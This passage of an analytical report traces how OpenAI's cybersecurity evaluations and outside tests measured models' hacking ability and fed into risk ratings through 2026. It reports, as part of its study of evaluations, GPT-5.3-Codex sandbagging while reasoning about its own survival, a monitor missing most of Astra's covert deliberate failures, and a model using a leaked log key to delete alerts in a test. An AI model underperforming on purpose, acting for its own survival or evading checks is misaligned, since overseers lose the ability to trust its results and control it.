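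| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | "Strong", with no percentage in the text |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Highest up to that point |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88%, according to a press report |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Saturated |
| 4 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 |

The 88% figure needs some caution. It comes from The Bitcoin Street Journal's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 rated high cybersecurity threat after capture the flag tests* (2026), and the text of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which gives the score only in a chart, doesn't confirm it. The article also treats the result as proof that GPT-5.4 can plan and carry out cyberattacks by itself, although OpenAI specifically warns that these challenges can't show that. The figure is still plausible because it lies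 between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 76% and the higher score at which OpenAI called the test saturated.

If it is right, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex probably scored about the same. OpenAI said GPT-5.4 Thinking's results across its hacking tests closely matched those of GPT-5.3-Codex. The professional score would then have risen by roughly 50 points between August and November, perhaps another 10 in December, and hardly at all over the next three months.

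GPT-5.5 Instant's result is an upper estimate of what ordinary users get. In ChatGPT, the model runs at low reasoning effort, so it thinks only briefly before answering. OpenAI tested it at a very high effort setting to measure the most it could do (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026).

### How compaction works

OpenAI attributes much of the jump to 76% to compaction, which lets a model keep working beyond the limit of its context window. When the window is nearly full, the model condenses the session into a shorter record and continues from it in a fresh window, and it can do this repeatedly. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI trained to do this, and OpenAI says it can stay coherent over millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

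Hacking challenges fill a model's context window quickly. Suppose a model scans a server and gets back 5,000 lines of output, and the only useful line reveals a forgotten login page. Without compaction, all 5,000 lines stay in the window, and repeated scans eventually fill it. Compaction lets the model keep a note about the login page and drop the rest. This only works if the model keeps the right details, and a line that looks irrelevant early on may later be needed to solve the challenge.

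The basic test seems to have stayed the same between GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI announced no new change to the challenges, and it still ran 16 rollouts of each and reported pass@12. But it let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max use up to ten context windows in its evaluations. GPT-5 wasn't trained to work across multiple context windows and presumably had to finish within one, so each of the newer model's attempts could be about ten times as long.

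The 27% and 76% scores therefore come from two models working under different limits. Comparing them is reasonable for judging risk, because an attacker could also use the longer attempts, but it is less useful for measuring how much the model's security skills had improved.

Scoring by pass@12 also makes the jump look larger. If every challenge were equally hard, 27% would correspond to about a 3% chance of success per attempt, and 76% to about 11%.

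### How much of the jump came from compaction

The best support for OpenAI's explanation comes from Irregular, which tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without making full use of compaction. It found the model about as good as GPT-5 or slightly worse. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 and 1. OpenAI's score had nearly tripled in the same period. The limited use of compaction is an obvious possible cause of the difference, although Irregular also used different challenges.

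METR tried the compaction software but, in the time available, didn't find that the model did significantly better than in METR's usual setup. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, a modest gain with a wide margin of error. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, saw slightly better results overall with compaction but worse results on some tests. Neither organisation was measuring capture-the-flag performance. Compaction can help only when a task is long enough to fill the context window, so it could matter a lot for hacking and little for many other tasks.

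The professional score started to climb with GPT-5-Codex, before OpenAI introduced compaction, so compaction can't explain the whole rise. Training on long programming tasks had evidently helped in other ways.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking performed about as well overall at hacking as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But it scored 11 points lower on CVE-Bench, a test with real web vulnerabilities, and OpenAI noted that the older model could work across several context windows. A week later, OpenAI credited GPT-5.2-Codex's record professional score partly to compaction.

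But Irregular's later results don't show a clear advantage for the Codex version:

| Irregular's average success rates | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% |
| Evasion | 53% | 52% |

Irregular produced these figures in a rerun for comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex. By then it was giving models up to 1,000 turns per challenge, compared with 50 when it tested GPT-5 for the August card. So a model could make a long attempt without OpenAI's method, at least on Irregular's challenges.

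Longer attempts generally seem to help. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 the following spring with up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its narrower hacking tasks, and results were still improving at that limit, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

The extra length probably explains a large part of the jump to 76%, and better training much of the rest. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the same challenges with one context window and again with ten, an experiment the model's card doesn't describe.

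### Whether the professional tier reached its ceiling

Scores on the professional challenges showed the first sign of a ceiling in February 2026, when GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2-Codex and OpenAI reported "no material change in peak CTF performance". Yet the share of scenarios passed in OpenAI's cyber range rose from 53% to 80%, so the professional challenges may have become too easy to measure the newer model's improvement.

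Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.3-Codex became better at running long operations but not at the skills that the professional tier measures. Irregular found it much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at simulated network attacks (86% against 68%) but no better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72% against 75%), the category closest to OpenAI's own challenges.

The later GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, and GPT-5.5 scored higher again, so at least some of the remaining challenges were solvable. The flat result in February therefore can't have been caused only by broken challenges. If GPT-5.4 Thinking did score 88%, it left 12% unsolved, which would be six challenges in a tier of 50.

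OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had "saturated this evaluation" and did not run the professional challenges on GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power. It ran CVE-Bench on both models. By OpenAI's account, professional scores rose from 27% to the test's ceiling in about eight months.

The ceiling applies only to pass@12, though, and a model can reach it while still failing many single attempts. Outside tests of GPT-5.5 found gaps of this kind:

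- **UK AI Security Institute.** On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% when it had five attempts and 66.7% when it had one. GPT-5.4 scored 71.4% and 52.4%. All four percentages would fit a set of 21 tasks, so a single task may be worth almost 5 points.
- **Irregular.** GPT-5.5 solved every challenge in the main suite at least once. Its average success rate was above 90% on network attacks and vulnerabilities, but only 54% on evasion.

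OpenAI looked for harder challenges. It could instead have kept the July 2025 set useful for longer by reporting pass@1, as it already did for CVE-Bench.

### The replacement set of 2026

By July 2026, OpenAI had moved to a new collection of 63 public challenges, saying that most of the challenges in "the initial set of CTFs we curated years ago" were fully saturated. It isn't clear how much of the July 2025 set that description covers. The July 2025 set was only a year old, but it may have contained many of the original challenges. The new test is called "Capture the Flag (Internal)", and OpenAI still describes its challenges as professional level.

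OpenAI ran the three GPT-5.6 models on the new test and reported the results in the family's first full system card. Sol, the flagship, scored 96.7%. The card's text gives no percentages for the other models, but it ranks Terra, the mid-priced model, second, followed by GPT-5.5, Luna and GPT-5.4. The test can therefore still separate weaker models, although Sol has saturated it.

This score starts a third series, which can't be compared with the previous two. Their ranking on the new set is evidence that Sol is ahead of GPT-5.4, but the gap between 96.7% and the reported 88% is not.

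OpenAI chose the 63 challenges because GPT-5.3-Codex had low solve rates on them even with a lot of computing power. This is a sensible way to find hard problems, but it also picks some that the model failed through bad luck. For example, a model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge will succeed at most once in twelve attempts about 27% of the time. If OpenAI kept every challenge with a result that low, GPT-5.3-Codex would probably score higher on a second run even if the model hadn't changed. The selection also puts GPT-5.3-Codex at a disadvantage against later models, because the challenges weren't chosen for those models' low solve rates.

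The method behind the 96.7% is also less clear. OpenAI's description of the test no longer mentions 16 rollouts or pass@12. Solving 61 of 63 challenges would give 96.8%, and solving 60 would give 95.2%, so the score can't be a simple count out of 63. It could be an average over repeated attempts, or a few challenges may have failed to run (58 out of 60 gives 96.7%). In the same card, OpenAI began to show results as curves across levels of reasoning effort, so a single score is less meaningful without the effort setting.

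Scores on the UK institute's own expert-level challenges were also close to the maximum by then. Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 85%, with margins of error of about 10 and 12 points. These scores support OpenAI's result because the institute ran its own tests, but the gap between the two models is too small to show reliably how far Sol was ahead.

Sol's 96.7% is the latest professional-level score that can be stated with confidence. A month later, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. It kept their cybersecurity ratings after testing them at maximum reasoning effort, according to the update's card, *GPT-5.6* (2026). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model at the Critical level, was out by 4 September, when Patience published an analysis of it, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

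It is unclear whether OpenAI has continued to publish professional capture-the-flag scores for the GPT-6 models. The July 2026 set would be of little use for measuring Astra's progress over Sol, because Sol had already solved about 97% of it. OpenAI had also listed the test as evidence for the High level and used a different test, on real and widely used software, to look for Critical capability.

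## Tests added beside the tiers

Deep research solved 47% of the professional challenges without browsing, but OpenAI concluded in February 2025 that releasing it posed no significant risk to the general public. It reasoned in part that capture-the-flag challenges leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. OpenAI promised better tests in the same system card and added several over the next year and a half.

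### What capture-the-flag challenges leave out

OpenAI listed several advantages that a capture-the-flag player has over a real attacker in the deep research card: one well-defined task, clear guidance that includes a hint about the approach, a linear path to the solution, little or no risk, and the knowledge that a vulnerability exists.

Knowing that a vulnerability exists helps a great deal. A player in the bakery challenge can keep trying file names because the organisers must have left a way in. An attacker on a real bakery's website might spend a week on a receipts page that has no flaw, and the owner could block them for sending odd requests.

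A real operation also requires an attacker to link several vulnerabilities over a long period, avoid defences, and tell important weaknesses from trivial ones. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that the challenges also omit phishing, false identities and adapting to what defenders do, and that they test only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills".

### Three promised remedies

In the deep research card, OpenAI said it would do three things:

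- expand its library of capture-the-flag challenges
- write its own small challenges that imitate behaviours in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use
- build a cyber range to test whole operations

The range appeared seven weeks later, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini. The challenge library became harder, but there is no sign that it grew. OpenAI said it had "over 100" challenges both before and after the July 2025 replacement, and the 2026 set has 63.

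The challenges based on attacker behaviours never appeared as a separate test in the main cards from o3 to GPT-5.6. OpenAI may have added the idea to the range instead. Some of the easier scenarios in the GPT-5 card require deep knowledge of one attacker behaviour and only a few linked steps, which is close to what OpenAI had promised.

### How the cyber range works

A range scenario is a set of virtual machines networked like a small organisation's computers. The model starts with access to one of them and has a goal, such as reaching sensitive data stored elsewhere on the network. It has the same kind of command line and hacking tools as in the capture-the-flag tests, but nobody tells it which machine is vulnerable.

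OpenAI began with two scenarios in April 2025. One imitated a small online retailer, with a web shop, office machines and cloud storage. The difficulty lay in exploring the network, finding the weaknesses and working out the order in which to use them, since none of the individual steps was new or especially advanced. The other scenario had only two machines. OpenAI admitted it wasn't very realistic but included it because a weaker model might be able to solve it.

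OpenAI ran both scenarios with three levels of help. The model received only the goal and a login, or a rough plan as well, or part of a working solution in code. o3 and o4-mini solved both scenarios fairly reliably with the code, but solved neither unaided or with the plan.

The plan got the models further into the retailer's network because it named the relevant machines and the rough order in which to attack them. They then got stuck trying to run their own code on the web server, so planning was not their only weakness. In the two-machine scenario, o4-mini reached without help every milestone that OpenAI recorded, but failed at the final exploit.

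This result supports OpenAI's complaint about capture-the-flag challenges better than any argument in the deep research card. o3 solved 59% of the professional challenges but couldn't get through a two-machine network that OpenAI had designed to be easy.

### From two scenarios to fifteen

OpenAI expanded the range to five scenarios for GPT-5 in August 2025 and gave each model 30 attempts. It stopped supplying solution code, which had made the task too easy. The main reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of the scenarios unaided. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved the two-machine scenario twice, and ChatGPT agent solved it once.

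OpenAI's main measure was still pass@12, which makes such rare successes look much more common. By the standard formula, two successes in 30 attempts give a pass@12 of about 65%, and one success gives 40%. The mini model succeeded in under 7% of its attempts.

With hints, the mini model solved the two-machine scenario consistently and two others occasionally. It was also the first model to complete the retailer scenario. OpenAI didn't consider these results a sign of significant risk, because the one scenario the model had solved unaided required little planning or depth of skill.

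In November 2025, OpenAI added four scenarios and changed the scoring. A model now passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, and the cards no longer report separate scores with hints. By February 2026, the range had 15 scenarios.

| Model | System card | Scenarios in the range | Scenarios solved unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-5-thinking | August 2025 | 5 | 0 |
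| gpt-5-thinking-mini | August 2025 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 9 | 6, with no result for one scenario |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, larger range | February 2026 | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | February 2026 | 15 | 7 (47%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | February 2026 | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 15 | 12 (80%) |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 15 | 11 (73%) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 15 | 14 (93%) |

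The improvement is far too large for any quirk of the scoring to explain. GPT-5 failed the retailer scenario in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed it in November. As with the professional challenges, the newer model could work across several context windows, so some of the gain probably came from longer attempts.

Small differences between the percentages mean much less. One scenario is worth almost 7 points, and a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail every attempt at a scenario about 19% of the time. Luck could easily explain why GPT-5.4 Thinking scored one scenario below GPT-5.3-Codex, a result OpenAI called "a step down".

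Two other details affect the comparison. GPT-5.2 Thinking's 47% counts four new scenarios that OpenAI never ran it on. It passed 7 of the 11 it attempted, or 64%. OpenAI also repaired a scenario called Leaked Token after discovering an unintended weakness during the release of GPT-5.2-Codex. In the results table, GPT-5.2-Codex is the only model before GPT-5.5 to pass that scenario, and it may have done so through the weakness. (OpenAI's commentary credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the pass instead, which the table contradicts.)

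### What the range adds, and what it still leaves out

One of the 2026 scenarios tests the same skill as a reverse-engineering challenge but without the instructions. OpenAI says the model has to notice that a server is running a modified program, locate a copy, find the flaw and use it against the server. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI supplied some of the technical details, which GPT-5.3-Codex did not need.

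Cyber ranges can also contain unintended shortcuts. In a scenario about evading security software, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts to finish the task. It then found a key that OpenAI had left in a log by mistake, used it to delete the alerts, and retrieved the flag. OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the model tried similar tricks without success, so OpenAI recorded a fail. A real intruder might well have used the key too, but the model's first success depended on an error in the test.

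OpenAI acknowledges that the range is still easier than a real network. It has less clutter hiding the best route, and no defenders to notice the model and try to stop it. The scenario with security software is a partial exception, because setting off too many alerts locks the model out for a while. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to pass that scenario.

By then, only one of the 15 scenarios remained unsolved. OpenAI left the range out of the table of tests in its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, probably because even a perfect model could have solved only one more scenario than GPT-5.5.

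### CVE-Bench and consistency

In November 2025, OpenAI added CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of 40 real vulnerabilities in free and open-source web applications. It is named after the CVE list, a public catalogue of known security flaws. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 because it had trouble getting the other six to work on its own systems.

The benchmark has two versions. In the "one-day" version, the model gets a description of the flaw and has to exploit it. OpenAI used the harder "zero-day" version, which gives only a general description of the task. OpenAI also withheld the application's source code, so the model had to probe the running website from outside.

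"Zero-day" here means only that the test gives the model no information about what to look for. Unlike zero-days in the usual sense, the flaws are already public, so a model's training data could include descriptions of some of them, just as it could include solutions to old capture-the-flag challenges.

OpenAI runs each challenge three times and reports pass@1 to test consistency. Its security experts consider the vulnerabilities relatively straightforward, so the test focuses on how often a model fails, since each failure can alert defenders.

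GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI interpreted the higher score as a sign that the newer model made slightly fewer errors and was therefore more consistent. But with three attempts at each of 34 challenges, the scores correspond to about 89 and 92 successes in 102 attempts. A difference of three successes is too small to show that the newer model was more consistent.

Later CVE-Bench scores changed little. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, and it described small gains over earlier models in the cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Because scores are already around 90%, the benchmark can hardly show a large improvement, though it can still reveal when a model has become less reliable.

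It also covers only web applications, whose flaws OpenAI considers less useful to attackers than flaws in operating systems. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could break into the most valuable targets.

### Looking for new flaws in real software

The range and CVE-Bench both contain weaknesses the testers know about. In April 2026, the GPT-5.5 card introduced VulnLMP, in which a model looks for unknown flaws in real, widely used software, including web browsers. OpenAI gives the model the source code and a system that can pursue many lines of investigation at once, sometimes for days.

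There is no hidden flag, so OpenAI must judge success another way. A crash is only a lead, because many crashes are useless to an attacker. Stronger evidence must be reproducible by OpenAI's checking system and show some control over the program, such as reading or changing its memory.

GPT-5.5 found several credible leads, some of which gave it that kind of control, but it didn't produce a complete working attack by itself. According to OpenAI, the model searched widely enough but was poor at judging which leads deserved more work and at turning a crash into something useful. OpenAI also says that supervisors redirected the investigations, so these results don't measure what the model would do entirely on its own.

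In July, GPT-5.6 Sol still produced no complete attack. OpenAI reported that it wasted less effort on dead ends and gained control through one memory flaw that GPT-5.5 had managed to use only to cause a crash.

VulnLMP comes closer to real attacks than any of OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests, but its results are harder to interpret. It gives no percentage to compare across models, and nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. If a model finds nothing, it may lack skill, or the software may have had no suitable flaw.

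In the same July card, OpenAI added three benchmarks that it called "informational", meaning that they have no threshold for either High or Critical:

- ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. It awards up to 16 points per flaw for progress towards a full exploit, so a model that gets halfway scores 50% and not zero.
- ExploitGym has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the core of the Linux operating system. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working exploit. An AI judge checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.
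- SEC-bench Pro has 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines. The model has to find and reproduce them from limited information.

These tests address several weaknesses of the older ones. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, ExploitGym is designed to exclude shortcuts, and all three go beyond web applications. Even so, OpenAI's models ranked in much the same order on ExploitGym as on the new capture-the-flag set, so the simpler capture-the-flag test was evidently still a reasonable guide to which model was better at hacking.

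### Irregular's later tests

Pattern Labs, which had found a moderate improvement in GPT-5, was renamed Irregular and continued to test OpenAI's models. The models' average success rates on its tests for 2026 are below. Those for the first three models come from OpenAI's system cards, and those for the last two from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Simulated network attacks | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Evasion |
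|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

Irregular has changed its challenges over time, so comparisons across the whole table are rough. Models went from failing most network and vulnerability challenges to solving all of them, but their scores for evading detection hardly changed. In 2025, o3 and GPT-5 had both scored 51% on evasion. Professional capture-the-flag challenges couldn't have shown this, because they have no defenders to avoid. OpenAI reports that Irregular named operational security, which includes staying hidden, as an area where GPT-5.5 was still too weak for its skills to transfer fully to real attacks.

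Irregular also built CyScenarioBench, a set of 11 long scenarios in which a model must plan an operation, choose between options, obey constraints and recover when something goes wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of them in February 2026, the same month it passed 80% of OpenAI's range. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five and GPT-5.5 solved seven.

Even GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 26% of its attempts, compared with 11% for GPT-5.4 Thinking in that model's own card and 9% in OpenAI's next card. Irregular also found that each success on these scenarios cost 2.7 times less with GPT-5.5, which matters to an attacker who can pay for many failed attempts.

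By September, Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because it consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". The two findings may be compatible, since a well-protected system is not necessarily fully hardened, and OpenAI may have given the model more time or better tools.

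### Tests by government institutes

AISI, the UK institute, has its own set of 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It resembles OpenAI's tiers, and its easier levels have met the same fate. GPT-5.5 solved 100% of the lower-difficulty tasks, so only the expert tasks can still separate the best models:

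| Model | Average pass rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 48.6% |

GPT-5.5's score here is higher than the single-attempt score of 66.7% in its system card, where OpenAI also said that another model had done better on that measure. AISI may have rerun or regraded some attempts after OpenAI finished the card. The card also lists 71.4%, but as GPT-5.4's score with five attempts per task.

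These rates would also fit 21 tasks with five attempts each. If that is how AISI tested the models, GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by three successes in 105 attempts, too small a difference to show which model is better. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is more convincing.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, including a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A week later, AISI reported two in ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No model had completed it before Mythos Preview, which succeeded in three of ten attempts.

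AISI's range is evidently harder than most of OpenAI's scenarios, since GPT-5.4 passed 73% of OpenAI's scenarios but never completed all 32 steps of AISI's range. AISI also publishes the number of successful attempts, which shows that GPT-5.5 usually failed. A "pass" in OpenAI's results could mean anywhere from one to 16 successes in 16 attempts.

AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small company network by itself if the network had weak security and the attacker already had access. Like OpenAI's range, the simulation lacked many of the defences that real companies use. GPT-5.5 failed a separate range that imitated an industrial control system.

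CAISI, its US counterpart, saw less change. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities, but CAISI's experts noticed only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model directly. Both institutes had access to a version that refused fewer hacking requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain the small improvement.

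### Which tests displaced the tiers

A new test supplements the tiers if it measures something they don't and OpenAI keeps reporting the tier scores beside it. It displaces a tier if OpenAI uses it in place of that tier's score. By this standard, nearly all the new tests are supplements:

| Test | First OpenAI card | Relation to the tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range | April 2025 | Supplement |
| July 2025 set | July 2025 | Displaced the original challenges |
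| CVE-Bench | November 2025 | Supplement to the professional tier; partly displaced the lower two |
| VulnLMP | April 2026 | Supplement |
| The 63 challenges of 2026 | July 2026 | Displaced the earlier professional challenges |
| ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro | July 2026 | Supplements |
| Tests by Irregular, AISI and CAISI | Various | Supplements |

CVE-Bench is the hardest to classify. OpenAI added it in the same system card in which it dropped the high-school and collegiate results, partly because of its "investment in more rigorous benchmarks". CVE-Bench checks whether a model reliably solves fairly simple problems, which an easier tier could also have done. But it has no cryptography or reverse-engineering challenges, so it doesn't measure everything the lower tiers did, even though it took their place in the card.

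OpenAI has kept the professional tier rather than replace it with another kind of test. Each time the challenges became too easy, OpenAI replaced them with harder ones of the same kind. In July 2026, it still listed a professional-level capture-the-flag test beside CVE-Bench.

OpenAI used the cyber range for a shorter time, although it came closest to testing what OpenAI said the challenges were missing. OpenAI's July 2026 table leaves it out, and so contains no test in which a model must move through a network of several machines. Readers have to rely on outside testers such as AISI and Irregular for those results.

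## How much the professional tier counted in risk verdicts

Until February 2025, capture-the-flag challenges were the only hacking test OpenAI reported to support its cybersecurity ratings. A year later, OpenAI treated a model as High for the first time, although that model did no better on the professional challenges than its predecessor, which OpenAI had placed below High. By then, OpenAI's best models already met the requirement for the professional score, and OpenAI treated the new model differently because of another test.

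| System card | Model | Cybersecurity rating | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to January 2025 | o1-preview, o1, o3-mini | Low | Capture-the-flag scores |
| February 2025 | Deep research | Medium | Capture-the-flag scores above the Medium threshold |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Low | Capture-the-flag scores |
| April 2025 | o3, o4-mini | Below High | Professional challenges and cyber range |
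| July and August 2025 | ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 | Below High | Capture-the-flag scores and cyber range |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | Professional and CVE-Bench scores both under their thresholds |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | Not consistent enough on CVE-Bench |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | Thresholds met on all three tests |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | High, as a precaution | Thresholds met on all three tests |
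| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | High | The same tests, plus a search for new flaws in real software |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | New professional challenges, CVE-Bench and the search for new flaws |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems |

### The reasoning from score to rating

To get from a solve rate to a risk rating, OpenAI has to assume three things:

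1. The challenges require the skills that a seriously harmful attack requires.
2. The score shows the best the model can do.
3. The threshold sits roughly where the model would become dangerous.

In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI said that past cyber incidents that caused severe harm had each required three skills: finding advanced exploits that are useful in practice, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. The professional challenges test only finding and using exploits. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, because a model that can't exploit a planted weakness is unlikely to break into a defended company, but a model that can may still set off alarms or fail to find its way through the company's network.

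Even a low score could understate the risk, because the attacker may be a person working with the model. Someone who already finds exploits easily might only need help with the rest of the operation, which the professional challenges don't measure. The Safety Advisory Group apparently had some doubts about OpenAI's account of how cyber harm could happen, too. After reviewing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it recommended investigating avenues of harm beyond the two in the framework.

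OpenAI based its risk rating of o1 on scores that were probably too low, since it seems to have tested an unfinished version of the model in an unforgiving harness. The low scores may not have changed the rating, because o3-mini scored higher than o1 on all three tiers and was still rated Low.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did this on biology and chemistry questions, according to OpenAI's card for the model. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release. OpenAI later told GPT-6 Astra to fail questions about dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch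 covert sandbagging.

Neither finding involved hacking challenges, and Astra was following instructions. Sandbagging can't have lowered Astra's cybersecurity rating, since Critical is the highest level. The result matters more for a future model that OpenAI clears because of a low score.

OpenAI publishes thresholds based on human performance for several of its biology tests. On a test about fixing errors in laboratory protocols, for example, the threshold is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. The text of the system cards contains no such threshold for the hacking tests.

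OpenAI's descriptions of the danger also differ. In its December 2025 post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said a High model could either build working remote attacks on well-defended systems using unknown flaws, or give real help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. The framework's definition is about removing bottlenecks through automation, so a model that gave a skilled intruder substantial help but automated little might fit only the post's description.

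### Low and Medium

Under the first version of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group examined the evidence further when a model reached or nearly reached an indicator threshold. The public evidence for the ratings of o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 consisted of capture-the-flag results.

Deep research was the first model OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity. Without browsing, it solved 55% of the collegiate challenges and 47% of the professional ones, enough to meet the Medium threshold. o3-mini had solved 21% of each and was rated Low. The threshold probably lay between 21% and 47% if it was a professional score, or between 21% and 55% if it was a collegiate one.

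These scores were rather indirect evidence for a Medium rating. Medium meant that a model made human operators much more productive, but OpenAI had tested deep research working alone. In the same card, OpenAI wrote that the challenges "are not representative of how cyber operations are conducted". It nevertheless considered the improvement large enough to call for more evaluation and monitoring. The rating was cautious, and it restricted OpenAI relatively little, because the framework allowed it to release a Medium model.

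### What deep research's 70% implies about High

With browsing, deep research solved 70% of the professional challenges. OpenAI said that the model's scores fell short of High even on this "most generous estimate," which included the contaminated attempts. This is a sensible way to use a contaminated score, because if an inflated score misses the threshold, the accurate score should miss it too.

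If High required a minimum professional score, that minimum was therefore above 70%. But OpenAI may have set the threshold on the collegiate tier, where it would have been above deep research's 91%, or on a combination of tiers. It may also have wanted evidence that these challenges couldn't provide, since High then meant exploiting hardened targets or carrying out a whole operation. Readers can't tell how close deep research came to the threshold.

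The 70% also doesn't indicate what thresholds OpenAI used later. Models scored much lower on the July 2025 set, so a 75% threshold, for instance, would have been harder to reach on it than on the old challenges.

In April 2025, OpenAI placed o3 and o4-mini below High because neither model could "sufficiently succeed" on the professional challenges or solve realistic cyber range scenarios without receiving part of the solution as code. The capture-the-flag scores alone might have been enough to rule out High. o3 scored lower on every tier than deep research had with browsing, so it would have missed any minimum score that deep research missed. However, OpenAI had published the new version of its framework the day before and didn't say whether the threshold had changed.

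o3's failure on the cyber range's two-machine network made the verdict more convincing, because it was easier to interpret than a score measured against an unpublished threshold. Pattern Labs ran its own tests and similarly concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

### Three tests, all of them necessary

The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card introduced the rule that later produced the first High rating. OpenAI matched one test to each of the three skills it had identified in past incidents:

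| Skill | Test |
|---|---|
| Finding and using advanced exploits | Professional capture-the-flag challenges |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | Cyber range |
| Working consistently | CVE-Bench |

OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for High. A model that failed the professional challenges would therefore stay below High regardless of its results on the other two. None of the tests included a well-defended target, so a model might pass all three and still lack the abilities that High describes.

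The rule doesn't fit the framework's definition perfectly. Under the definition, a model can reach High in either of two ways, by automating whole operations or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. But the rule requires success on every test. A model that could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software but was poor at moving through a network would seem to be High by the second route, yet it would fail the cyber range.

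OpenAI answers that harmful incidents of both kinds had required all three skills. This is plausible for past attacks, but OpenAI doesn't name the incidents in the card, so outsiders can't check. OpenAI also assumes that future attackers will need the same mix of skills from the model, though a criminal group might supply some of them itself.

OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max missed two of the thresholds for "potentially High" capability, those for professional CTFs and CVE-Bench, though it called both results strong. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI objected that even occasional mistakes, if they formed a consistent pattern, were incompatible with large-scale attacks. Irregular's results supported the verdict, as it found no sign that the model could automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or make it possible to find and exploit useful vulnerabilities.

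### The test that decided the first High rating

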